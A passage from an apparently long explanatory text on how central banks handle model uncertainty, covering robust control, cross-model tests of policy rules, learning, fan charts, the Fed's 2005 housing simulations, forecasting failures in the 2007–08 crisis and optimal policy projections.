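A central bank may also want to change its policy rate sharply, because a large move reveals more about how the economy responds. In *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, Volker Wieland weighed this motive against Brainard's argument for caution and found that the best policy was usually still less aggressive than one that ignored the uncertainty.

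### Preparing for the worst model

Brainard's formula requires probabilities, and policymakers who doubt their model may not trust any they could write down. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control, an engineering method that does not require probabilities. The policymaker starts with one reference model, considers every model within a set distance of it, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

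In the notation of optimal control, Hansen and Sargent add an extra disturbance, w:

y(t+1) = A·y(t) + B·c(t) + e(t) + w(t)

The policymaker picks c to make the loss small, and an imaginary opponent picks w to make it large, subject to a limit on the sum of the squares of w. If the limit is zero, this is ordinary optimal control. Economists usually keep the limit small enough that a statistician with the available data could not easily tell the distorted model from the original. Because w can depend on past conditions, it can represent moderately wrong coefficients or shocks that last longer than expected.

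The inflation example shows why the method often prescribes stronger action. If the fraction of inflation that carries over could be anything from zero to one, the worst case is one, so the policy has to guard against all of it carrying over.

| What the bank assumes about the fraction | Output it gives up | Excess inflation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly one half | 2.22 | 1.78 |
| Zero or one, with equal odds | 2.40 | 1.60 |
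| Anything from zero to one, preparing for the worst | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Even in Brainard's example, a bank that prepares for the worst case acts at full strength. It then misses by 0.5 either way, whereas a setting of 0.8 misses by 0.6 if policy turns out to be weak. The same doubt about k therefore justifies caution if the bank wants to minimize its average miss, and full strength if it wants to minimize its largest one.

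According to the Bank of England article, Sargent found that a robust rule for a small open economy could be more aggressive than the ordinary optimal one, because the main danger was that shocks would last longer than expected. Alexei Onatski and James Stock also found mostly aggressive rules, but some were cautious.

Robust control covers only modest errors, partly because the opponent is allowed only small disturbances. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, also cite Sargent's own point that these disturbances still feed through the reference model's other equations, which stay the same. The disturbances can make a shock last longer, but they cannot make people who plan ahead extrapolate from the past instead.

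### Running one model's policy in another

In 1988, Bennett McCallum had instead proposed trying the same rule in several models built on competing ideas. *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 2003) did this with five models of the American economy. One was a small New Keynesian model. The other four, including the Fed's main model and one by John Taylor, were larger and fitted to data.

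They found the best rule for each model and then ran it in the others. They compared its loss there with that of the best simple rule for that model that moved interest rates no more than it did. In one set of tests, stable inflation counted three times as much as stable output. The rule tuned to the small model produced a loss 174 per cent above the benchmark in a model with much more sluggish inflation and output. The rule tuned to the sluggish model produced a loss 831 per cent above the benchmark in the small model.

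Levin and colleagues also tested ten rules from earlier research, most of which raised the policy rate when forecast inflation was above target. Only two of the ten gave a single outcome in all five models. A bank that reacts very strongly to a distant forecast may ensure that inflation will be back on target by the forecast date, wherever it starts. Nothing then determines where inflation is today, and it can jump just because people expect it to. One rule raised the policy rate by about 35 percentage points for each point that inflation was forecast to be above target 15 quarters ahead, and it did not give a single outcome in any of the models.

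They then searched for the rule with the lowest average loss and rounded its coefficients:

policy rate = last quarter's rate + 0.4 × (inflation forecast a year ahead − target) + 0.4 × output gap

With the same weights as before, this rule was at most 16 per cent worse than the benchmark in any of the five models. But if the bank cared only about inflation, the rule was 278 per cent worse in one model and 379 per cent worse in another. All five models also assumed rational expectations, so they shared an important weakness.

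Levin and Williams therefore made the test harder. They used a model in which everyone looks ahead, one in which people only extrapolate from the past, and one in between, in which people look ahead but have habits. The table shows the percentage by which the loss in each model exceeds the loss under the best policy for that model. The loss gives inflation and output equal weight, and changes in the policy rate half as much.

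| Policy | Run in the forward-looking model | Run in the model with habits | Run in the backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the forward-looking model | 0 | 84 | unstable |
| Best for the model with habits | 144 | 0 | 68 |
| Best for the backward-looking model | 49 | 32 | 0 |
| Simple rule with the lowest average loss | 26 | 15 | 12 |

By the same formula, the American economy's loss in the 1970s was about 125 per cent higher than in the 1990s. Using the wrong model's policy could therefore do as much damage as a return to the economic performance of the 1970s, and in one case the economy never settled.

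The instability came from a feature that works well in the forward-looking model, where the best simple rule starts from one and a half times last quarter's policy rate. If nothing else changes, a rate one point above normal becomes 1.5 points above, then 2.25, then 3.4. People in that model foresee the increases and cut their spending at once, so the bank rarely has to make them. In the backward-looking model, people don't react in advance, so the bank has to keep raising the rate, and by the time spending responds, the rate is far too high.

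Marc Giannoni applied robust control to the forward-looking model, and the resulting rules put even more weight on last quarter's interest rate than the optimal policy did. By guarding against small errors in one model, he moved further from a policy that would be safe in the other models.

The compromise rule worked because losses rose slowly as the settings moved away from the best ones, a property Levin and Williams call fault tolerance. The backward-looking model performed badly if the rule carried over more than about 75 per cent of last quarter's rate, but the forward-looking model did nearly as well with a carry-over much lower than its best setting, so one rule could suit both. With no weight on output, no rule worked well in both models, and even the best compromise was 127 per cent worse than the optimum in the forward-looking model.

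When they tried the compromise in five more models, it did between 5 and 52 per cent worse than the best policy for each model, a result they called reasonable but not stellar. They also tried minimising the largest loss across the original three models. The model with habits had high losses under any policy, so this method produced a policy suited mainly to that model. In the backward-looking model, that policy did 89 per cent worse than the best one.

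### When people have to learn

The cross-model tests changed many assumptions at once. In *Learning, Expectations Formation, and the Pitfalls of Optimal Control Monetary Policy* (2008), Athanasios Orphanides, by then at the Central Bank of Cyprus, and John Williams changed only one. They gave the central bank a correct model of how the economy responds to expectations, but a slightly wrong one of how people form them.

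Their model has one equation for inflation and another for unemployment, both estimated on American data for 1968–2004. Inflation depends half on expected inflation for the next quarter and half on last quarter's inflation, and each point of expected unemployment above the natural rate lowers it by about 0.3 points. The loss is the variance of inflation, plus four times the variance of unemployment around its natural rate, plus the variance of changes in the policy rate. Since unemployment moves about half as much as the output gap, a weight of four on unemployment gives the output gap the same weight as inflation.

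Instead of having rational expectations, people have to work out how the economy behaves from the data. Each quarter they take inflation, unemployment and the policy rate, fit a VAR with three past values of each, and use it to forecast. They then update the coefficients:

new coefficients = old coefficients + κ × (a correction based on the latest forecast error)

The gain, κ, determines how fast people discount old data. In the main case it is 0.02, so a figure from ten years ago has about 45 per cent of the weight of the newest one. The average age of the data is the same as if people weighted the past 25 years equally. Most estimates of the gain are between zero and 0.04.

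These people forecast well. Under the optimal-control policy, their typical error for next quarter's inflation is 1.43 points, compared with 1.35 under rational expectations. But their coefficients keep changing, because they continually discard old evidence and a run of unusual shocks can mislead them.

Orphanides and Williams computed the optimal-control policy under rational expectations and then simulated 10,000 years of quarterly data with learning. They did the same for two simple rules. Both start from last quarter's policy rate and respond to a forecast of inflation over four quarters. The level rule, which takes its form from the five-model study, also responds to the level of unemployment:

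change in policy rate = 1.05 × (forecast inflation − target) − 1.39 × (unemployment − natural rate)

The change rule responds to how much unemployment has just moved:

change in policy rate = 1.74 × (forecast inflation − target) − 1.19 × (latest change in unemployment)

| Policy | Loss under rational expectations | Loss with learning, κ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal control | 6.65 | 13.39 |
| Level rule | 6.97 | 9.78 |
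| Change rule | 7.43 | 10.66 |

The loss under optimal control doubles. Compared with optimal control, the level rule produces a loss about 5 per cent higher if people have rational expectations, but 27 per cent lower if they are learning. Almost all of that reduction comes from steadier inflation, since unemployment and interest rates contribute almost the same amount to the loss under both policies.

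Optimal control fails here because it relies on people understanding the plan. After an inflation shock of 1.3 points, the optimal policy raises the interest rate by only about 0.3 points. With rational expectations that is enough, since people know the bank will keep policy tight until inflation is back on target. People who are learning see inflation stay high for several quarters and conclude from their next regression that inflation is persistent. If this raises their forecast by 0.4 points, for example, actual inflation rises by 0.2, and they use the higher figure in the following regression. Both simple rules respond more strongly to inflation and stop this process early.

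Orphanides and Williams rejected the obvious remedy, computing the optimal policy with learning included, because the bank would have to know exactly how people learn and the calculation was too hard for models of the size central banks use.

They gave the optimizer a different loss function instead. They still computed policy under rational expectations, but searched for the weights on unemployment and interest-rate changes that minimized the true loss when people were learning. With a gain of 0.02, the best weights were 1.2 instead of 4 for unemployment and 0.2 instead of 1 for interest rates. The true loss fell from 13.39 to 10.23, still slightly worse than under the level rule. With a gain of 0.03, the best weights were only about a tenth of the true ones. This amounts to appointing Rogoff's strict central banker, though the purpose here is to guard against the bank being wrong about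 expectations rather than against its temptation to create inflation.

In the models described so far, the central bank knew the natural rates. In *Imperfect Knowledge and the Pitfalls of Optimal Control Monetary Policy*, Orphanides and Williams (2008) had the bank estimate them. When the bank wrongly assumed the natural rates were constant, the safest weights for it to place on unemployment and interest rates were at most a fifth of the weights in its true objective.

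Rules that respond to changes in unemployment are especially useful here, because a bank that puts the natural rate of unemployment a point too low, as policymakers did in the 1970s, still measures those changes correctly. In an earlier paper, *Monetary Policy with Imperfect Knowledge*, Orphanides and Williams (2005) compared a rule of this kind with a Taylor-type rule in 12 versions of a similar model, with different learning speeds and different movements in the natural rates. They tuned both rules on the assumption of perfect knowledge. The Taylor-type rule's loss ranged from 12 to 70, and the other rule's from 9 to 18. Retuning the Taylor-type rule to do well on average across the 12 versions cut its worst loss to 28, mostly by making it respond more to inflation and less to unemployment.

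These simulations probably exaggerate the danger in one respect, because the simulated bank follows the same failing policy for 10,000 years. A real committee would notice that inflation kept missing the target. Levin and colleagues made the same point about their own tests. But the committee would still have to work out why inflation was off target, and judging by the 1970s, that could take a long time.

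### Suites, averages and fan charts

Central banks mostly dealt with model uncertainty less formally. In *Monetary Policy in an Uncertain Economy*, Feldstein describes two looser approaches alongside robust rules and formal optimisation. One is to follow an informal guide such as the Taylor rule or an inflation target. The other is to judge each case by weighing how likely and how harmful the possible outcomes are, which matters most when the risks are lopsided.

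A suite of models helps with that kind of judgement. If two models give different forecasts, the staff can look for the assumption that causes the difference and ask the committee which version it believes.

Model averaging is more mechanical. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, their average has half the expected squared error of either. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the expected squared error by only 5 per cent. In the Bayesian version, each model's weight rises or falls according to how probable it made the actual data. If two models start with equal weights and the new data were three times as probable under the first, the weights become three quarters and one quarter. But models that differ only in how they treat a rare event make ordinary data almost equally probable, so their weights can stay almost the same through many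 quiet years.

Averaging the models' advice is riskier than averaging their forecasts. In Brainard's example, the best stimulus is 2 in a model where policy is weak and 0.67 in one where it is strong. The average, 1.33, has an expected squared miss of 0.56, almost three times the 0.20 from a stimulus of 0.8. It is better to test each candidate policy in every model and choose the one with the lowest average loss, as Levin and his co-authors did.

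In 1996 the Bank of England began publishing its uncertainty about inflation as a fan chart. The chart showed the most likely path of inflation in the darkest shade, with lighter bands on either side until they covered 90 per cent of the probability. Staff took the initial width from the Bank's past forecast errors. Policymakers could then widen or narrow the fan, or tilt it if they thought the risks were greater on one side.

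The chart's forecast for each date joined halves of two bell curves at the most likely value of inflation. If that value is 2.5 per cent, with a spread of 0.8 below it and 1.2 above, the probability that inflation exceeds 2.5 per cent is 1.2/(0.8 + 1.2), or 60 per cent, and average inflation is about 2.8 per cent. By widening the upper spread, a committee could show that it was worried about high inflation without changing its central forecast.

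Past forecast errors reflect wrong models as well as bad luck, so a fan chart based on them allows for more than the random shocks inside any single model. But the errors also reflect the conditions of their time, so after a calm decade the fan will be narrow unless someone widens it by hand. In his 2024 review, Bernanke recommended dropping the charts.

Orphanides and Williams acknowledged that nobody can prove a policy robust, because it may fail in a model no one has considered yet. Brainard varied a coefficient in an existing equation, robust control considers only models close to an existing one, and averaging gives no weight to models left off the list. Levin and Williams tested their compromise rule in eight models that differed in how they treated expectations and in how sluggish prices were. Banks could not fail in any of the eight, so the good results could not show how the rule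 would perform if one did.

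## What the models missed in 2007 and 2008

In late June 2005, five Fed economists briefed the rate-setting committee on whether houses were overvalued, who would bear the losses if prices fell, and what a fall would do to the economy. House prices later fell by roughly as much as the economists had assumed, but the recession was far worse than in any of their simulations.

### The housing simulations of June 2005

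Joshua Gallin, of the Fed's staff in Washington, compared house prices with rents, much as an investor compares share prices with dividends, and concluded that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 per cent. Richard Peach of the New York Fed presented figures that made this harder to judge. According to the exhibits in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005), a home cost 3.47 times the median family's income in 2004 by the standard index, up from 2.67 times in 1977. By an index that holds the quality of new homes constant, the ratio was 2.36, lower than in 1977.

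Andreas Lehnert, also from Washington, looked at the lenders. Most borrowers had substantial equity in their homes, but if prices fell by 30 per cent, about 35 per cent would owe more than their homes were worth. Investors held many of the riskier loans through pools of mortgages, which Lehnert described in his exhibit as "exceptionally transparent".

John Williams, who had tested policy rules across models with Andrew Levin, ran the simulations. He assumed that by the end of 2007 house prices would be 20 per cent below the staff's forecast. Households would lose $3.6 trillion of wealth, or 30 per cent of a year's GDP.

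In the Fed's models, that loss affected the economy mainly through consumption. Households eventually cut their annual spending by about 3.75 cents for each dollar of wealth they lost, according to *Housing and the Monetary Transmission Mechanism* (Mishkin, 2007). A loss of $3.6 trillion would therefore reduce spending by $135 billion a year, or about 1.1 per cent of GDP. Williams then added further problems by hand.

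| Scenario | Peak unemployment if the Fed follows a Taylor-type rule |
|---|---|
| House prices fall by 20 per cent | 5.4% |
| Consumers also lose confidence and borrow less against their homes | 5.85% |
| Investors also demand an extra 0.75 points on long-term bonds | 6.1% |

Unemployment was a little above 5 per cent in the forecast that assumed no fall in house prices. The worst scenario raised it by about one percentage point, an increase that usually accompanies a loss of about 2 per cent of output. Unemployment hardly rose if the Fed foresaw everything and followed the optimal path, cutting its rate below 1 per cent by the middle of 2006.

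House prices fell by between a fifth and somewhat more than a quarter, depending on the index, and the fall took longer than Williams had assumed. Unemployment reached 10 per cent in October 2009, and output fell by about 4 per cent.

The small effects had looked plausible in 2005 because a larger loss on shares had done limited damage. American shares lost $8.5 trillion of their value after March 2000, more than twice the loss in the housing scenario, yet unemployment peaked at only 6.3 per cent. Williams did warn that the Fed had less room to cut its rate in 2005 than in 2000.

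Glenn Rudebusch of the San Francisco Fed gave the committee a decision tree for bubbles. A central bank should try to deflate a bubble only if it can identify it, a crash would do large damage that is hard to offset, and interest rates are a good tool for deflating it. Williams's simulations suggested that the Fed could offset the damage. The committee decided not to use monetary policy against house prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed Won't Target Housing Market*.

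### What forecasters expected as the crisis began

In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, told Congress that the trouble with subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) seemed "likely to be contained". In June the Fed's staff forecast growth of 2.2 per cent for 2007 and 2.5 per cent for 2008, both slightly above their May forecasts (Federal Reserve, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee*, 2007). In August Frederic Mishkin, then a Fed governor, wrote that the financial system "appears to be in good health". In its September briefing, the New York Fed (2007) was more optimistic about growth than the Washington staff, although it recommended a lower policy rate.

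In October 2007 the New York Fed's economists forecast growth of 2.6 per cent for 2008. Based on forecast errors from 1986 to 2006, they could expect to be within 1.3 points of the outcome 70 per cent of the time. *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter 2011) reported that statisticians by then put growth in 2008 at −3.3 per cent, 5.9 points below the forecast. The first official estimates for 2008 had shown only a mild fall, so anyone judging the economy at the time was relying on misleading data.

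Unemployment figures are hardly ever revised, which makes them a fairer test. In April 2008 the same New York Fed economists underestimated unemployment at the end of 2009 by 4.4 percentage points, or more than six million people. If forecast errors followed a bell curve fitted to the previous two decades, an underestimate that large would have a probability of about one in a billion. Economists call those unusually stable decades the Great Moderation. In *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, Ng and Tambalotti (2012) tried to measure how much that stability had made such a recession look nearly impossible. The New York Fed's economists saw a risk of recession throughout, but until the autumn of 2008 they put the probability of one this deep at no more than 15 per cent.

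On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the committee left its rate at 2 per cent. One participant expected "a period of quite slow growth", according to the transcript quoted in BloombergQuint's *Why So Many Economic Forecasters Missed the Great Recession*. The president of the New York Fed missed the meeting because the insurer AIG was close to collapse. Bernanke later called the decision "almost certainly a mistake", according to AIER, an American economic research institute.

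The European Central Bank had gone further in the wrong direction. On 3 July 2008 it raised its main rate from 4 to 4.25 per cent. Inflation in the euro area was about 4 per cent, mostly because of oil and food, and the bank feared that wages would follow. Its staff had just forecast growth of between 1 and 2 per cent for 2009. But the euro area was already in recession. In 2009 output fell by about 4.5 per cent and inflation averaged 0.3 per cent. A quarter of a point can't have caused much of that slump, and the bank reversed the rise in October. Still, it had tightened policy in response to a temporary rise in oil prices, which Taylor had warned against in 1993.

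### How accurate the forecasts had been before

Two former Fed officials, Donald Kohn and Brian Sack, later called the errors of the staff, the committee and nearly all other forecasters "massive by historical standards" (quoted in Information Transfer Economics, *Forecasting the Great Recession*, 2018). Forecasts had not been good in the calm years either.

The best evidence comes from Edge and Gürkaynak's 2010 paper, *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* They estimated the Smets–Wouters DSGE model more than 300 times, using only the data that forecasters had on each date. They compared its forecasts with those of a Bayesian VAR, which is a statistical model, and with Greenbooks from 1992 to 2004, the forecasts that the Fed's staff wrote for each committee meeting. The DSGE model had smaller errors than both, except for inflation in the very near future.

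They next measured how much of the variation in inflation and growth each forecast captured. A perfect forecast would score 100 per cent. The table shows the scores for forecasts four quarters beyond the latest data.

| Forecast | Variation in inflation captured | Variation in GDP growth captured |
|---|---|---|
| DSGE model | 2% | 8% |
| Bayesian VAR | 4% | 1% |
| Greenbook | 2% | 0% |

Someone who forecast the period's average growth and inflation every time would have done about as well as any of the three. This benchmark is a little unfair, because nobody knew those averages in advance. The DSGE model usually beat a forecaster who repeated the latest figure, but the 95 per cent range for its inflation forecasts six quarters ahead was 3.6 percentage points wide, which is of little use to a committee with a 2 per cent target.

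Edge and Gürkaynak point out that a successful central bank makes inflation hard to forecast. If it sees inflation coming, it raises interest rates and prevents most of it, so the inflation that remains is mainly what nobody foresaw. Correct and incorrect models will then both forecast badly. The 1990–2004 forecasting test that had helped persuade central banks to adopt DSGE models was therefore a weak test of whether those models were right.

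They also extended the comparison to early 2010, using an average of about 50 private forecasts in place of the Greenbook. A year ahead, the DSGE model and the private forecasters both missed the recession. As each quarter approached, the private forecasters improved because they could use monthly data and the news, whereas the model used only quarterly figures. The model also predicted deeply negative interest rates because it had no lower limit on them.

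Volker Wieland and Maik Wolters reached a similar result with six models and five American recessions. The models' average forecast was nearly as accurate as professional forecasts, especially three to four quarters ahead and during recoveries. Wickens, in *How Useful are DSGE Macroeconomic Models for Forecasting?*, reviewed their work alongside studies from several central banks. DSGE models, statistical models and official forecasts all failed to predict the recession that began in 2007. Once it started, they all predicted too quick a return to normal.

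Wickens blames the forecasting failure on the parts of the economy that the theory does not explain. A DSGE forecast depends on the future path of variables such as productivity and the return that households require, which the modeller can only extrapolate from the past. In the Smets–Wouters model, a jump in the required return fades quickly, so the forecast shows the economy recovering almost at once. Afterwards, economists can use the same model to attribute the slump to shocks to investment and the required return, but this mostly restates that investment fell and credit became expensive.

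In 2015, Nicholas Fawcett and three colleagues at the Bank of England evaluated COMPASS, the Bank's DSGE model, using the data available at the time of each forecast. Forecasts from every source became much worse after the crisis, especially the model's forecasts of GDP. When they added a survey of near-term growth expectations to the model, it did as well as forecasts based on judgement. Naked Capitalism's *Why Central Bank Models Failed and How to Repair Them* (2016) cites this study as evidence that the model failed during the crisis. But the Bank didn't adopt COMPASS until 2011, so nobody had relied on its forecasts in 2008.

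### Losses at banks

The most obvious explanation for the failure is that the models left out banks. This fits the difference between the fall in share prices in 2000 and the fall in house prices in 2007. Households and pension funds had bought most of their shares without borrowing, so their losses largely ended with them. But banks and other lenders had financed the mortgages they held almost entirely with borrowed money.

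Suppose a bank has loans of 100, funded by capital of 5 and borrowing of 95. It loses 2 on mortgages, which leaves loans of 98 and capital of 3. If its creditors insist on capital of at least 5 per cent of loans and nobody will invest more, it has to shrink its loans to 60, so a loss of 2 reduces lending by 38. If the bank sells assets to do this, their prices fall and other banks make losses too. Williams's simulations included none of these effects. He could add lower confidence and higher borrowing costs in the bond market by hand, but he had to guess their size, and recent experience gave him no reason to guess high.

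The models' lack of a banking system does not fully explain their failure, however. Wickens notes that the Swedish central bank's official forecasts, its DSGE model and its statistical model all missed Sweden's 2001 downturn, which did not involve a banking crisis. Such models seem to miss most turning points, so adding banks might have led them to forecast a deeper recession but still get its timing wrong.

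### When the average moves

The econometricians David Hendry and Grayham Mizon (2012) attribute forecast failures to location shifts, which are unexpected changes in the average around which a quantity moves. They found that British GDP between 2008 and 2011 was consistent with this explanation.

Suppose an economy grows by 0.6 per cent a quarter on average, and half of any deviation carries over to the next quarter. If growth drops to zero, a model fitted to the past predicts 0.3 per cent for the next quarter, then 0.45, then about 0.53. But if the average has also dropped to zero, growth stays at zero and the model makes the same over-optimistic forecast every quarter. The forecasts that Wickens reviewed followed much the same pattern.

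A forecaster can limit later errors by lowering the model's constant after the first miss, an adjustment called an add-factor. If the shift does not last, the adjusted forecasts can become too low, and American growth turned positive again in the second half of 2009.

In VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises*, Hendry and Mizon criticize DSGE models in particular for assuming that people plan using the law of iterated expectations. Under this law, your best guess today of what you will expect tomorrow is what you expect now. If you think a coin is fair, for example, you expect a 50 per cent chance of heads, and you expect to think the same tomorrow. But if someone swaps it overnight for a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, today's expectation is wrong, and it takes many tosses to find out. Hendry and Mizon compare a model built on this law to a fire station that burns down whenever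 there is a fire.

Hendry and Mizon also generated artificial recessions by changing quite different parts of a small model, and the recessions looked almost identical. People living through one could not have told what had changed until long afterwards. According to the Oxford Martin School, Hendry and Mizon propose embedding theories in larger statistical models that allow for past shifts and other influences.

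*Reply to Hendry and Mizon*, a post on the blog longandvariable, objected that the argument applies only to DSGE models whose parameters and size of shocks are fixed. Economists can let both change over time, although they then have to make assumptions about how. In the forecasting studies, private forecasters who were free to change their minds did no better a year ahead, which also counts against singling out DSGE models. Location shifts explain well why forecasts stayed wrong once the slump had begun, but not why a fall in house prices caused the slump.

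### How far users were to blame

Potter, who worked at the New York Fed, put much of the blame on its economists. They had found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, and treated that as a reason not to worry about a crash. They had assumed that financial markets were efficient, and so had hardly studied the new kinds of mortgage. They understood by mid-2007 that a financial crisis was possible, but did not work out its effect on jobs and output until 2008. He thought the biggest failure was complacency after two decades in which stability had seemed easy to maintain.

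None of these mistakes came directly from a model. The Greenbook was a judgemental forecast, and no equation had led Lehnert to call the mortgage pools transparent. But the models did support the belief that policy could offset a housing slump, a belief that was also common outside the Fed. In November 2007 the Congressional Research Service's *Would a Housing Crash Cause a Recession?* reminded Congress that the government could use fiscal or monetary policy to counteract a fall in spending.

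Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Mathias Trabandt defended DSGE models on similar grounds in 2018. They accepted that the models had not predicted the crisis, but blamed the whole profession for overlooking how vulnerable lenders outside the regulated banking system were to a run. Like Kocherlakota, they attributed the models' lack of finance to America's post-war experience, in which even the savings bank failures of the 1980s and the stock market crash of 1987 had done little harm to the wider economy.

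This is a good answer to anyone who thinks older models or human forecasters would have done better. It is less convincing as an excuse for the models' contents, because the modellers chose to rely on post-war American data, which excluded the deep recessions that banking crises had caused in Sweden and Finland in the early 1990s and in the United States in the 1930s.

### Models with finance added afterwards

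After the crisis, economists added financial frictions to their models. These are obstacles that make borrowing more expensive when borrowers or lenders are financially weak. Most economists built on the 1999 model by Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist, in which weakened firms pay more to borrow and so invest less, which pushes asset prices down further.

Breuss (2018), in *Would DSGE Models Have Predicted the Great Recession in Austria?*, tested eight DSGE models on the Austrian recession. He estimated each model twice, first on data up to early 2008, before Lehman failed, and then on data up to that autumn, and compared its forecasts with what happened. For five of the models, the score is the typical error in 2008–2010 divided by the range of the actual data, so lower is better.

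| Model | Includes finance? | Data to early 2008 | Data to autumn 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions with lending between banks | Yes | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Smets–Wouters | No | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Smaller Smets–Wouters with financial frictions | Yes | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| European Central Bank's area-wide model | No | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Austria and the euro area | No | 0.88 | 0.40 |

Breuss concludes that models with features of the financial crisis succeeded in forecasting the recession. The model with lending between banks performed best, but the ordinary Smets–Wouters model was a close second. The version with financial frictions did worse than the ordinary model in these years and missed the turning point when it had only data from before Lehman's failure, though it performed best over the longer period to 2016.

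Both models that include finance were built after the crisis, when their designers knew which mechanism had mattered. A fair test would also include the models someone might have built in 2006 to guard against other disasters, such as a collapse of the dollar.

American studies that Breuss reviews are also mixed. Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide found that financial frictions improved the Smets–Wouters model's forecasts for 2008–09, but that DSGE models still did no better than the Greenbook or private forecasters. Marcin Kolasa and Michał Rubaszek found that including frictions in housing finance improved forecasts a great deal during the crisis. In normal times, adding financial frictions did not consistently improve the central forecasts and worsened the estimated ranges around them. A central bank that chose its model by its forecasting record up to 2006 might therefore have rejected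 one with financial frictions, even though those frictions would have improved its forecasts in the crisis.

Forecasts made in real time are better evidence. Liberty Street Economics' *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018) reports that after the recession, the New York Fed's DSGE model produced forecasts as accurate as those of private forecasters, and considerably more accurate on growth than the Fed committee's median forecast. But the committee's forecasts were not very accurate, and the Fed's staff had also kept overestimating growth after they recognised the recession, according to AIER.

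### The people who warned

Two months after the Fed's housing briefing, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, spoke at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, about how investment managers were paid. Suppose a manager collects 2 a year for insuring others against a disaster that costs 50 and has a one in twenty chance of happening each year. The business loses 0.5 a year on average, but there is a 60 per cent chance that the manager will go ten years without a disaster and look skilful the whole time. Managers whose pay depends on beating their rivals have a reason to take such risks, and to take the same ones as everybody else.

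Rajan added that banks kept some of the riskiest parts of the loans they sold, and that lending between banks could freeze if they began to doubt one another. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise misguided.

Claudio Borio and William White, of the Bank for International Settlements, had argued at the same conference in 2003 that low inflation could hide a dangerous boom, because a central bank that sees no inflation has no reason to raise rates while borrowing and asset prices push each other up. Borio and Philip Lowe had tested the idea on 34 countries in 2002 and found that crises tended to follow when credit and asset prices were both far above their trends. Their indicator did not rely on a theory of how households plan, but it could not predict when a crisis would begin.

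These warnings came from studying incentives and past crises, which the main forecasting models left out. They were more useful as descriptions of a weakness than as forecasts. A central bank that had raised rates in 2003 because of them would have slowed a weak recovery, perhaps without stopping the boom. Many economists had also warned of a run on the dollar, but the dollar rose during the crisis. Forecasters had numerous signals before 2008, as Potter later acknowledged in *Models only get you so far*, but the difficulty was deciding which ones to act on.

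### Acting outside the models

The Fed responded faster than its forecasts alone would suggest. It cut its rate from 5.25 per cent in September 2007 to 2 per cent by the end of April 2008, including a cut of 0.75 percentage points in January between scheduled meetings. Officials described this as insurance against a bad outcome that their central forecast did not predict. The main exception was in September 2008, when the Fed left the rate unchanged, but by December it had cut the rate close to zero.

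The models did not include the Fed's other measures. From December 2007 the Fed auctioned loans to banks, and it later lent to investment banks, to AIG and to companies that could not sell their short-term debt. In November 2008 it announced it would buy $500 billion of mortgage-backed securities. In a standard DSGE model such purchases have no effect, because a single household owns everything and does not care which assets the central bank holds for it.

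Officials relied on history instead. Bernanke had studied the bank failures of the 1930s as an academic, and in 1873 the British journalist Walter Bagehot had argued that a central bank should lend freely to sound borrowers in a panic. The panic eased in the first half of 2009, though economists still argue over how much each programme helped.

Potter's example of a good response is the stress test that American regulators gave 19 large banks in early 2009. The regulators assumed a longer and deeper recession than most forecasters expected, rather than trying to improve the forecast. They estimated each bank's losses in that recession and told ten of the banks to raise an additional $75 billion of capital in total. Potter argued that such a recession was less likely to happen if banks could keep lending through it. Unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, higher than the 8.9 per cent the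 regulators had assumed, but by the end of the year nearly all of the ten banks had the capital they needed.

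## Model-optimised interest-rate paths, 2005–2014

In June 2001 the Fed economist Robert Tetlow used FRB/US to calculate an optimal path for the policy rate, starting from the staff's own forecast. The staff soon began showing such paths to the committee, 25 years after Kalchbrenner told members that nobody seriously advocated setting policy this way. *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model* (Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider, 2014) reports that the briefing papers included interest-rate projections of this kind in December 2008, when the Fed cut its rate almost to zero.

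### Keeping the forecast and changing the rate

The control studies of the 1970s relied on a model's account of the economy, which the Fed's staff usually adjusted heavily before they believed it. Svensson and Tetlow (2005), in *Optimal Policy Projections*, described a way to keep those adjustments. Lars Svensson was then a professor at Princeton. In the notation of optimal control, the model becomes

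y(t+1) = A·y(t) + B·c(t) + z(t+1)

where z replaces the unpredictable shock. The economists take the staff's forecast and the policy rate it assumes, and solve for the values of z that make the equation reproduce the forecast exactly. These values are the staff's judgement, much like the add-factors of earlier decades. The economists then keep z, drop the assumed policy rate and search for the path with the smallest loss.

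Suppose that in the toy economy inflation is 2 per cent, the output gap is zero and the policy rate is 3 per cent. The model forecasts a gap of zero for the next period. The staff forecast −1 because they hear that banks are refusing loans, so they add a judgement of −1 to the spending equation. A policy rate of 1 per cent would then close the gap, since −1 − 0.5 × (1 − 2 − 1) = 0. If the loss is the squared gap plus the squared change in the rate, the best rate is 2.6 per cent, which leaves a gap of −0.8. Without the staff's judgement, the best rate would have been 3 per cent.

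The method requires the model to describe the effects of interest rates as the staff see them, even if the staff forecast by other means. It also assumes that the forecasters' judgements stay the same whatever the central bank does. For example, forecasters can include a judgement that there is a stock market bubble, but the optimizer can't account for a higher rate bursting it unless somebody adds an equation for that.

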